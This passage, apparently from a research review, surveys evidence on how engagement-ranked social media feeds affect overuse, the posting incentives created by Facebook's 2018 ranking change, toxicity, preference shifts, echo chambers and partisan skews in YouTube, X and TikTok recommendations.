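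Allcott and colleagues estimate from these responses that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The excess was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The researchers had guided participants through setting their limits, so a feature that an app only offered in its settings would probably have a smaller effect.

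Cutting use improved wellbeing only a little. The group that received payments gained 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration and less distraction, with no significant change in happiness, depression or anxiety. The group that set limits gained 0.04 standard deviations, which could have been chance. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year across American users, but they also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to its American users. On these figures, people can use an app more than they want to and still be much better off than without it.

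The experiment gives some empirical support to the impulsive self in the two-selves model, but it weakens the model's prediction that users quit when visits stop being worthwhile. In the model, users know how much time they will waste. *Digital Addiction* (2022), the original paper on the experiment, reports that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how habits form. Someone who underestimates the wasted time may keep opening an app well past the point where the model predicts they would leave.

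Allcott and colleagues measured the use of whole apps and did not compare ranked feeds with unranked ones. Messages from friends and notifications also draw people back, so it is unknown how much of the 48 minutes is due to ranking. The experiment also predates the spread of short-video feeds, which may be harder to stop watching.

### Staying because everyone else does

Estimates of a platform's value usually come from asking people how much money they would need to give it up while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that this method can count a harm as a benefit. If someone uses Instagram only because being the one person without it would be miserable, that person will demand a high price to leave. The price then includes compensation for a misery that Instagram's popularity created.

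Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks on their own. They also asked how much each student would pay, or need to be paid, if every participating student at their university left too. Money was at stake because the researchers could later make a participant a real offer at a random price and hold them to their answer. A 2026 policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, gives these averages for people who used the platforms.

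| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would be better off if everyone left, by their own valuation | 60% | 46% |
| Share who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

The same students who wanted $55 to leave TikTok on their own would have paid $24 for everyone to leave together. Including non-users raised the average to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram, which suggests that a platform can make people who don't use it worse off. Users who wished a platform didn't exist most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. For comparison, only 5% of students would have preferred a world without a maps app.

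Fewer than half of Instagram's users put a negative value on it, so a minority with strong feelings must have pulled the average below zero. Among TikTok users, 60% would have been better off with a month's shared break, but only 33% wanted a world without the app. Some people may want a month off with all their friends without wanting to lose the app for good. Bursztyn and colleagues also acknowledge that college students' preferences may differ from those of older users and children.

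In the two-selves model, this kind of pressure lowers *W*, the value of being elsewhere. At a moreishness of five sixths, the user in the earlier example gained nothing from a visit and was about to quit. If all their friends join and life off the platform becomes lonelier, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.8, the net benefit of a visit rises from 0 to 2. The user stays, although the feed hasn't changed, and an A/B test would count them as retained. Switching to a chronological feed might not free the user to leave, because their friends would still be on it.

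## How ranking changes what people post and want

A feed that gave every user what they wanted could still harm the public. Suppose 1,000 people in a town enjoy a post that mocks a local family, and all of them later say it was worth their time. If the family doesn't use the app, neither clicks nor satisfaction surveys will measure the harm to them, which is an externality. Users can also harm each other. If every voter prefers a feed that attacks the other party, politics may become more bitter than any of them wanted, and one voter who switches to a calmer feed changes almost nothing.

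*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates such a conflict and scores the recommender, the users and society separately. Simulated people either cooperate with their contacts or cheat them, and they tend to copy contacts who do well. People who are cheated look for a new contact, the recommender suggests one, and each replacement counts as engagement. Always suggesting cheats produced the most engagement and the least cooperation, while always suggesting cooperators produced the least engagement. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement usually left society worse off than those trained to spread cooperation. Carvalho built much of the conflict into the model by assuming that only dissatisfied people engage, so the simulation shows that the three scores can diverge but not how often they do on real platforms.

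### The feedback loop

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes a loop in which an algorithm learns from data on people's behaviour and changes what they see, which affects how they behave next. Small differences can grow with each pass. If a system shows someone few gardening videos, it collects little evidence that they like gardening, so it keeps showing them few.

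*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides the best causal evidence for this loop. It studies a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, for which 28 celebrities recorded videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of its users, stopping for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second.

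The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after it ended. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It had rarely shown them any, so it had little data to correct the mistake. The reminders supplied that data, and it then recommended more celebrity entertainment.

Because the platform chose the users at random, the campaign must have caused the extra use. The role of the recommender's learning is less certain, since the platform did not test a version without learning from people's responses to the reminders. Some viewers may also have developed a new taste for celebrities. But feeds did change after the campaign, so learning is probably part of the explanation. An A/B test that ended with the campaign would have missed the later effect.

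### Facebook's 2018 change

Ranking also affects the people who write posts. In January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts it expected to start conversations. *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) described the aim as more connection between people and less solitary consumption of media. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site but get more out of it. Facebook also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually leave, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents.

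Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the same leak, lists the measure's points for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment needed only about five different words to count as significant. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were, by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger therefore earned a post 9 points, compared with 0.3 for a stranger's like.

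To choose these weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also drew on experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. Facebook therefore set the weights partly to influence how much people posted. A researcher who discussed the internal note with Metz pointed out that it mentions no survey about the content of posts or comments.

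The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users generally improved. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted, but according to a 2019 research note cited by Metz, MSI increased time spent in the News Feed and revenue. Both could be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook. But many users said in surveys that summer that the quality of their feeds had declined.

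Publishers noticed a change in which posts did well. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care struggled. A Facebook researcher then found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative, and that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

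Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same, according to a report dated April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

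Parties and publishers have an incentive to blame Facebook for their own choices, and BuzzFeed had just lost 13% of its traffic. Outside data are consistent with their claims but don't prove them. Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism, reported in 2019 that articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns had risen on Facebook since the change, but noted that they might have risen anyway. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study in which shares of posts by local Republican parties doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties by early 2019. The study names the ranking change as a possible cause, but Facebook had changed the ranking for nearly everyone, so there was no unaffected group of parties for comparison.

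Facebook's data scientists attributed part of the problem to a setting called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people were likely to comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. Facebook reduced the setting's role for civic and health information in spring 2020, after early tests showed that this limited the spread of false content. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg said he would not if it meant a material loss of MSI. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to likely comments and shares on political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 5 million posts by 40 news organisations and found that news had become less visible.

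The "angry" emoji attracted the most attention. Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that from 2017 Facebook's ranking gave every emoji reaction five points and a like one point. Facebook later cut "angry" to 1.5 points and then, in autumn 2020, to zero. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on the ranking. This is a good argument against the claim that anger dominated the whole feed. But a party that mostly writes about its opponents can't expect many "love" reactions, and five points for "angry" still rewarded it for provoking people.

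Facebook's spokesman answered the broader accusation by saying that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. His reply did not address the narrower claim in the staff memos that the ranking rewarded angrier posts.

### Hostility and the supply of posts

Posts about political opponents spread further. Steve Rathje and colleagues analysed nearly 3 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news media and members of Congress, according to Hedrih's *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (2025). They measured how much sharing increased with each extra word of a given type.

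| Each additional word | News media | Members of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing negative emotion | +5% to +8% | +12% to +45% |
| Referring to the other political side | +35% to +57% | +65% to +180% |

Negative words generally went with more sharing, but with less sharing for conservative media's posts on Facebook. Mentioning opponents predicted sharing much better than negative language in general did. A mention isn't necessarily hostile, but posts that mentioned opponents also drew more "angry" reactions, the most popular emoji reaction in the data.

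These are correlations. People can share only what they see, and the platforms' algorithms had already shown some posts more widely than others. Politicians may also name their opponents more often on days of big political news, when people share more of everything.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that engagement ranking gradually selects what people produce. People see which posts spread and write more like them. Those who don't adapt may lose their audience and post less, so the mix of posts can change even if nobody changes their political views. Munger made a similar argument earlier in the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, where he calls the audience's feedback to producers by far the largest effect of social media.

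If they are right, experiments that change individual feeds will miss much of the effect of ranking. A participant who gets a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have spent years learning what the engagement ranking rewards. Clementson uses this to explain how experiments on political attitudes can give mixed results while ranking still poses a serious risk.

Clementson's argument is plausible but hard to refute, because a finding that someone's feed had no effect on them doesn't count against it. A direct test would give randomly chosen authors more exposure when they post calmly and then track what they write. Facebook's experiments with extra likes and comments came close, but the company used them to predict how many posts people would write. To test the claim, it would also have needed to compare what they wrote.

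### Changing what users want

A recommender can also raise engagement by changing its users' tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* why training for long-run engagement rewards this. A system trained only for immediate engagement picks whatever the user will respond to now. A system trained on months of engagement can get more of it by steering users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, for instance because the platform has more videos to match them.

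A hypothetical user watches local history videos for 6 minutes a day and would watch celebrity gossip for 5. After ten days of gossip, the user would develop a taste for it and watch for 10 minutes a day. Over 30 days, history would yield 30 × 6 = 180 minutes of viewing, and gossip would yield 10 × 5 + 20 × 10 = 250. A system that maximizes immediate viewing time would therefore show history, while one that maximizes viewing over the full 30 days would show gossip. The second system would change the user's tastes even though no engineer designed it to.

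Carroll and colleagues propose measuring the shift by comparing a user's engagement with the engagement the same items would have received if the user's preferences had developed without the recommender:

shift = sum of (engagement under actual preferences − engagement under undisturbed preferences).

If the user's taste for gossip would otherwise have stayed at 5 minutes a day, the shift is 250 − 150 = 100 minutes. Nobody can observe undisturbed preferences, so the researchers approximate them by predicting how tastes would change if a system recommended items at random. A designer can then penalise large shifts during training. The penalty is deliberately cautious, so it also discourages harmless changes, such as learning to enjoy jazz.

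In simulations, the long-run system scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one on the researchers' measure, which accounts for these shifts. The short-sighted system scored 40% worse than one trained with the penalty, so short-term optimisation also changed users' preferences. But the simulated users followed a mathematical model of how tastes change, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of harmful shifts on real platforms had not been measured.

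Later work leaves much of that gap open. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their tastes, but it does not measure how many do so. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a large experiment, separates changes in how much people viewed from changes in how likely they were to share toxic posts. Toxic sharing fell mainly because people viewed fewer posts, which suggests that their habits were harder to change than their exposure. The sleep-reminder experiment does not measure preference change, because viewing data can look the same whether a recommender discovers an old taste or creates a new one.

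### What happens when toxic posts disappear

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested whether platforms profit from hostility. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. After two weeks of observation, the extension spent six weeks hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for half of the participants. Text counted as toxic if a classifier predicted that at least three in ten readers would find it rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The extension hid 7% of posts, comments and replies, which cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

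Engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations across the three platforms. On Facebook, people spent 9% less time and saw 27% fewer ads, or 2.3 fewer a day. On Twitter, they saw 6% fewer ads. At Facebook's average price of $6.72 per thousand ad views, the lost views are worth about 65 cents per person over six weeks, a small amount that becomes large on a platform with billions of users. A company that showed 27% fewer ads would have to charge about 37% more per ad to earn the same revenue. Advertisers might pay more to appear in a cleaner feed, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found little evidence that they would pay enough.

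Some of the lost time went to competitors. Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 related websites where the extension hid nothing, mostly other social media such as Reddit. A platform can therefore lose users' time to rivals if it is the only one removing toxic posts. Each platform might lose less if they all removed them.

The toxicity of participants' own posts also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid anything they wrote. This is causal evidence that what ordinary users see changes what they post, and some of the benefit goes to readers outside the experiment. It does not confirm Clementson's argument, which concerns how authors respond to the reach of their own posts rather than to what they read.

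A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people helps explain the loss of engagement. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, though doing so earned them no money. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again, but not posts that merely contained swearing. Curiosity can therefore lead people to engage with posts they would rather not have seen.

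However, hiding toxic posts can worsen the viewer's mental health. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, repeated the intervention with 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. Hiding toxic posts raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect. Participants who had toxic posts hidden from them also felt lonelier, perhaps because the extension had removed arguments among their friends and political allies as well.

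This is a real example of an externality. The same post may make one reader feel less alone and encourage another to attack a minority, and the researchers cite evidence that online hate speech contributes to violence. A platform that judged its filter only by its effect on users' mental health would have had good reason to switch it off.

Other ways of reducing toxicity may have smaller drawbacks. Northwestern University (2026) reports an eight-week experiment with 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a social network similar to X. One feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. Its users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform no less. Such a feed could still reduce a company's advertising revenue, even if users enjoy it.

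### Testing Lerman's account

Lerman combines these effects into one explanation of how accurate predictions can produce bad outcomes. Platforms optimise for behaviour they can observe, which reflects quick, emotional reactions more than considered judgement. Feedback loops then reinforce those reactions and, across millions of people, produce unintended effects such as polarisation. The evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

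| Step | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking favours reactions over considered judgement | Milli and colleagues' comparison of feeds | Direct comparison for political tweets in 2023 |
| Reactions change later recommendations | Luo and colleagues | Randomised, but the software's learning is inferred |
| Exposure changes what users do and post | Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Randomised |
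| Ranking changes what publishers and parties produce | Facebook's internal reports; Rathje and colleagues | First-hand accounts and correlations |
| The whole loop polarises a society | Mathematical models and correlations | Inferred |

Recommenders do not always adapt quickly when users' reactions change. In the toxic-post experiment, platforms kept sending the treated users as much toxic content as they sent everyone else, even though the extension kept those users from seeing or reacting to it. Six weeks of missing reactions may have been too weak a signal to change the recommendations. The sleep reminders, by contrast, gave the recommender new reactions to learn from.

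Lerman cites MusicLab as evidence of collective effects. In this experiment, people chose among unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. Different songs became hits in separate groups given the same songs, and a song's quality was a poor predictor of its success. This is good evidence that ranking by popularity can magnify early luck. But MusicLab did not test political choices, and the models Lerman cites show only that hostility between groups could produce lasting division.

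Lerman also applies the account to mental health, arguing that feeds promote idealised bodies and lifestyles because envy holds people's attention. The experiment on toxicity and mental health does not test this claim, because it removed rude text but left flattering photographs in place.

Lerman concludes that better predictions will not help while platforms pursue the wrong objective, and may make matters worse. The two-selves model supports this, because a system that predicts impulses more accurately can waste more of a user's time. Lerman also argues that some values, such as stable preferences and a diversity of views, require limits on optimisation and can't be protected by adding terms to an engagement score. This second claim is harder to defend, because ranking changes in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Lerman calls promising, modestly reduced polarisation without much loss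 of engagement. If such gains last, and grow when whole platforms adopt the changes, changing the score may achieve more than Lerman expects.

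## Do recommender systems create echo chambers?

A feed that learns from people's reactions could change the political content they see in three ways, and in public debate people often call all three echo chambers. The feed could narrow towards each user's own views, as the filter bubble hypothesis predicts. It could favour one political side for everyone. Or it could show people more hostile posts from their opponents, which is closer to the opposite of an echo chamber.

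In a hypothetical example, the table gives the right-wing share of the political posts in two users' feeds.

| Feed | Left-leaning user | Right-leaning user |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 30% | 70% |
| Narrows towards each user's views | 20% | 80% |
| Favours the right for everyone | 40% | 80% |
| Shows more hostile opponents | 40%, with more attacks on the left | 60%, with more attacks on the right |

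The right-leaning user gets 80% right-wing posts whether the feed narrows or favours the right, so researchers must also check the left-leaning user's feed to tell which is happening. The left-leaning user gets 40% right-wing posts whether the feed favours the right or seeks out hostile opponents, so researchers must also read the posts to tell those two apart.

### Sharing networks, exposure and media diets

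Of the 129 studies that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support.

Researchers' findings largely depend on whether they measured sharing networks, exposure (what appears on people's screens) or whole media diets. Network studies mostly find echo chambers, while surveys mostly do not. In 85 of the studies, researchers analysed platform data, usually by linking users who interacted, using software to find clusters among them and checking whether the members of each cluster shared political views. Another 20 were surveys, nearly all of which asked about social media in general or people's whole media diet.

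In the review, network studies link heavy online activity with echo chambers, while surveys find that politically engaged people are less likely to be in one. This contradiction may arise because the same person can share only one side's posts but read posts from both.

Each method also has its own bias. Network data over-represent the most active and partisan users, and some researchers infer people's politics from their position in a network and then use those politics to explain the network, which is circular. Surveys depend on memory, and people tend to exaggerate how varied their reading is. The count of 76 to 26 therefore doesn't reliably show how many people live in echo chambers. It is also weighted towards the United States, which 54 of the studies covered. Studies from the US and UK supported the hypothesis more often than those from Germany, France and the Netherlands, perhaps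 because networks are more divided in countries where society is more divided.

Network studies rarely separate the algorithm's influence from the users' own. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) try to separate the two with a simulation fitted to five years of retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets. The simulation first determines which posts people see and then which they retweet. In the simulation, switching everyone to a chronological feed made the audiences of different groups of accounts overlap more in every month. However, the model assumes that Twitter's recommender shows people what similar users have retweeted, so part of this result follows from the assumption. Its monthly estimates of segregation also correlated only moderately (0.61) with the real values.

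### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

Facebook's own researchers published the first large study of exposure. *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015) tracked news stories over six months in 2014 and 2015, from friends' posts to users' feeds and then to their clicks. It counted a story as cross-cutting if the story appealed mainly to people on the other political side, judging by who shared it. The full paper, *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, drew on 10.1 million users.

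| Cross-cutting share of news | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If stories came from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 23% | 34% |
| Seen in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked on | 20% | 29% |

Friendships made by far the largest difference for liberals. Ranking lowered the share of cross-cutting stories by only about one percentage point for either group, which made liberals 8% less likely to see a cross-cutting story that a friend had shared than a like-minded one, and conservatives 5% less likely. The study covered only people who stated their politics on their profiles, about 9% of American users.

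It also treated friendships as the users' own choice, although Facebook suggests friends. Messing, who co-wrote the study, accepts this criticism in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023). Facebook's friend recommender may therefore have caused some of the 22-point difference between random sharing and friends' sharing, but nobody has measured how much.

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, repeated the analysis for 208 million American users during the 2020 election and included posts from pages and groups. They found high ideological segregation, which was greater in the news people saw than in the news they could have seen, and greater still in the news they engaged with. Only conservatives consumed one large segment of the news on Facebook, and there was no equivalent segment for liberals.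 The conservative segment also contained most of the stories that Meta's fact-checking partners had rated false.

The study measures segregation with an index that runs from 0, when liberals and conservatives see the same things, to 1, when they share nothing:

segregation = average conservative share of the audience for what conservatives see − the same average for what liberals see.

The result depends on whether researchers apply the index to websites or to individual stories. Suppose conservatives on Facebook get half their links from a conservative newspaper and half from YouTube, where they watch only conservative videos, while liberals get half from a liberal newspaper and half from YouTube, where they watch only liberal videos. The index is 1 when applied to stories, but only 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 when applied to websites, because YouTube's audience as a whole is evenly mixed. If Facebook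 then stopped showing YouTube links, the website index would rise to 1, although neither group would see any less of the other side.

Messing thinks something like this happened. In a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), he points out that the rise in segregation after ranking appears when the researchers compare websites but practically disappears when they compare stories. González-Bailón and Lazer reply that the average hides differences between sources. Ranking increased segregation in posts from friends and pages and greatly reduced it in posts from groups. They add that the cluster of users seeing only conservative news grew after ranking by either measure.

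Both sides largely agree that story-level data are a better test than outlet-level data. *Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) shows why, using data from Facebook and on sharing by 1.6 million Twitter accounts. Partisans pick the stories that suit them from many outlets, so a newspaper can have a balanced audience overall while few of its stories do. This weakens many of the studies that found no echo chambers, because they scored whole outlets rather than individual stories. It also means that Facebook users were more segregated than the website figures suggest, though ranking added little to this on average.

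Comparing Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one also gives mixed results. In Messing's reading of a 2020 experiment with about 23,000 users, ranking showed people more posts overall from both like-minded and opposing sources, and fewer from moderate ones. When he counted only political posts, ranking showed people less from like-minded sources. He also notes that ranking seemed to show both liberals and conservatives more liberal news, and he suspects this was because more conservative posts broke Facebook's rules or came close to doing so. If so, moderation rather than engagement would explain that shift.

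### YouTube and the viewer's own choices

Someone who watches a far-right video that YouTube recommended might have found it anyway. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much difference the recommendations make, using automated accounts that copy real viewers. The study used 125 viewing histories from a large American panel, most of them from people who watched far-right news. For each history, four accounts first watched the same 60 videos from it, so that YouTube would treat them alike. One account then watched that person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed recommendations. Of those three, one took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one took a random suggestion from the sidebar and one took a random suggestion from the homepage.

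On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person watched. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and grew with the amount of far-right news in their history. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right suggestions practically disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos, whether the history contained 30 or 120 videos, but lasted longer on the homepage.

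This is good evidence that YouTube does not steadily pull passive viewers towards extremes, at least since it changed its algorithm in 2019. It is weaker evidence that people's tastes alone explain what they watch. The researchers treat the real person's viewing as a measure of preference, but that person had also been choosing from YouTube's recommendations. A far-right viewer can pick the most extreme of 30 suggestions every time, while the automated accounts took the first or a random one. The recommender could therefore make suggestions that are moderate on average and still supply everything such a viewer wants.

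Viewers with no history can also receive a skewed selection. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1.31 million recommendations collected in more than 12,000 YouTube sessions with fresh browsers during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Each session played a random video from the national news section for about five minutes, then let autoplay choose four more. Politicians of the far left and far right appeared disproportionately often, YouTube's own creators did better than the press and radio, and autoplay maintained both imbalances.

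Personalisation can't explain a skew towards far-left and far-right politicians that appears before YouTube has any data about the viewer. The algorithm may not be the cause either. Figeac and colleagues did not compare the recommendations with an alternative feed, so these politicians may have appeared often because they posted more videos or had larger audiences. Their finding is also compatible with that of Hosseinmardi and colleagues, because a selection can be too extreme for a newcomer and still be milder than what a committed far-right viewer would choose.

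YouTube may also narrow the political topics users see, rather than the opinions. *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (2026) compared male-coded and female-coded accounts that did not differ in political activity. The female-coded accounts received 57% of the political recommendations, and those shown to the male-coded accounts covered a narrower set of issues.

### A rightward tilt on X

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 synthetic accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, beginning on the day of the US presidential election. The language model GPT-4o controlled the accounts. It played 14 characters, whose ages, backgrounds and political views the researchers took from census and survey data, and decided whether each character would like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move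 on. Every account browsed both the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. For each type of post, the researchers calculated

amplification = (share of the "For You" feed ÷ share of the "Following" feed) − 1.

| Type of post | Share of "Following" feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +22% | +25% |
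| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) | −17% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +80% | −4% (not significant) |
| Pitting groups against each other | 14.0% | +32% | +37% | +26% |

A 23% amplification raises the number of right-leaning posts from about 15 to 18 in every hundred. The increase was nearly the same for left- and right-leaning accounts, which is consistent with a feed that favours right-leaning posts for everyone. Left-leaning posts fell only for right-leaning accounts, which suggests that the feed also narrowed what those accounts saw to some extent. A study of only right-leaning accounts would have appeared to show a clear filter bubble.

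The "For You" feed includes posts from strangers, so these figures reflect the effect of those added posts as well as the ranking. They may also understate X's influence. The accounts followed users picked from X's suggestions, so X had already helped shape the chronological feed used as the baseline.

The tilt could partly reflect the weeks after Donald Trump's victory, when his supporters had more to celebrate. But Huszár and colleagues had already reported in 2022 that Twitter's algorithmic timeline amplified right-leaning political content (cited in Li and Gao, 2026, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*). Their study drew on a randomised test with real users, so the tilt is unlikely to be just a quirk of synthetic accounts. X has since rebuilt its ranking, so neither study describes the current feed.

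The toxicity figures are consistent with a feed that shows left-leaning users hostile opponents, but they don't prove it, because the scoring software measured how rude posts were without recording whom they targeted. Milli and colleagues' audit gives more direct evidence. It found that engagement ranking in 2023 showed people more hostility towards political opponents, including attacks on their own side. Epstein and colleagues attribute a similar mismatch in values to users' replies. The synthetic accounts never wrote replies, so their own replies can't be the cause here. X may have learned from similar users who did reply, or from the accounts' clicks to read other people's replies.

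### Attacks on Democrats on TikTok

TikTok's "For You" feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so users have less control over it than over a feed built on accounts they follow. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues tested the feed with accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. Each account first watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Over 27 weeks, the accounts received more than 280,000 recommendations.

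Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than those trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the other side than the Republican accounts did, and most of it attacked Democrats. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that attacks on their own party made up 14.2% of what the Democratic accounts saw and 5.8% of what the Republican accounts saw. Democratic accounts saw opposing content mainly on immigration, crime and foreign policy, while Republican accounts saw it mainly on abortion.

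Popularity alone does not appear to explain the skew in TikTok's recommendations. Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models to predict how large the skew would be if it came only from likes, comments, shares and follower counts, and the actual skew was well above every prediction. Popularity may still explain part of it, since Biswas, Sabet and Lin (2025) found in *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* that toxic and partisan videos drew more engagement.

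Differences in the training videos are harder to rule out. The researchers matched the two parties' channels for popularity, but more of the Republican channels belonged to independent creators and more of the Democratic ones to elected officials. TikTok may have found it easier to match a taste for independent creators, whatever their politics. In a survey of 1,008 American TikTok users, Republicans were more likely to report seeing positive content about their own side, which supports the main result. Neither the audit nor the survey shows whether TikTok intended the skew.

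### Which pattern appears where

| Platform | Narrows towards the user's views | Favours a side for everyone | Shows hostile opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2014–2020 | Slightly for posts from friends and pages; the reverse for groups | Possibly towards liberal news | Not tested |
| YouTube, 2021–2022 | No, on average | Towards both extremes in French news | Not tested |
| X, 2024 | For right-leaning accounts | Towards the right | Likely for left-leaning accounts |
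| TikTok, 2024 | More for Republican than Democratic accounts | Towards Republicans | For Democratic accounts |

The filter bubble is thus the least well supported of the three patterns, though it is the most famous. The direction of the tilt also varies. In an earlier audit, published in 2023, Ibrahim and colleagues found a left-leaning skew in YouTube's American recommendations, so engagement ranking does not always favour the right. The tilt may depend on who posts on a platform, what its moderators demote and what is in the news at the time.

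### What synthetic accounts can't show

Researchers who infer people's politics from their clicks are relying on behaviour that the feed has already influenced. Morosini and colleagues avoided this problem by using synthetic accounts and assigning each one its politics before it saw any posts. Unlike most users' accounts, however, these were new, so the audits of X and TikTok describe a user's first days or weeks, not the effects of years of use. They also had no friends or family on the platform, whose posts might offer opposing views or displace political content entirely.

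The accounts also behaved artificially. GPT-4o may wrongly predict what a conservative pensioner would like, and its instructions required some action at least once every five posts. The TikTok accounts watched what came up, whereas a real user might swipe past an attack on their party within a second and lead TikTok to show fewer. The results are also uncertain because only 323 of the 567 TikTok runs produced usable data, as phones lost their connection or TikTok flagged the accounts as automated.

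Synthetic accounts playing fourteen characters can show that X treats some kinds of user differently, but not how many real people get each kind of feed. They also can't show whether people who see many attacks on their party come to dislike the other one. Measuring such effects on attitudes requires experiments with people.

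## What feeds do to political attitudes

Researchers have changed the feeds of randomly chosen people and then used surveys to measure their affective polarisation and their views on policies and events, such as immigration or the war in Ukraine.

### Hearing from the other side

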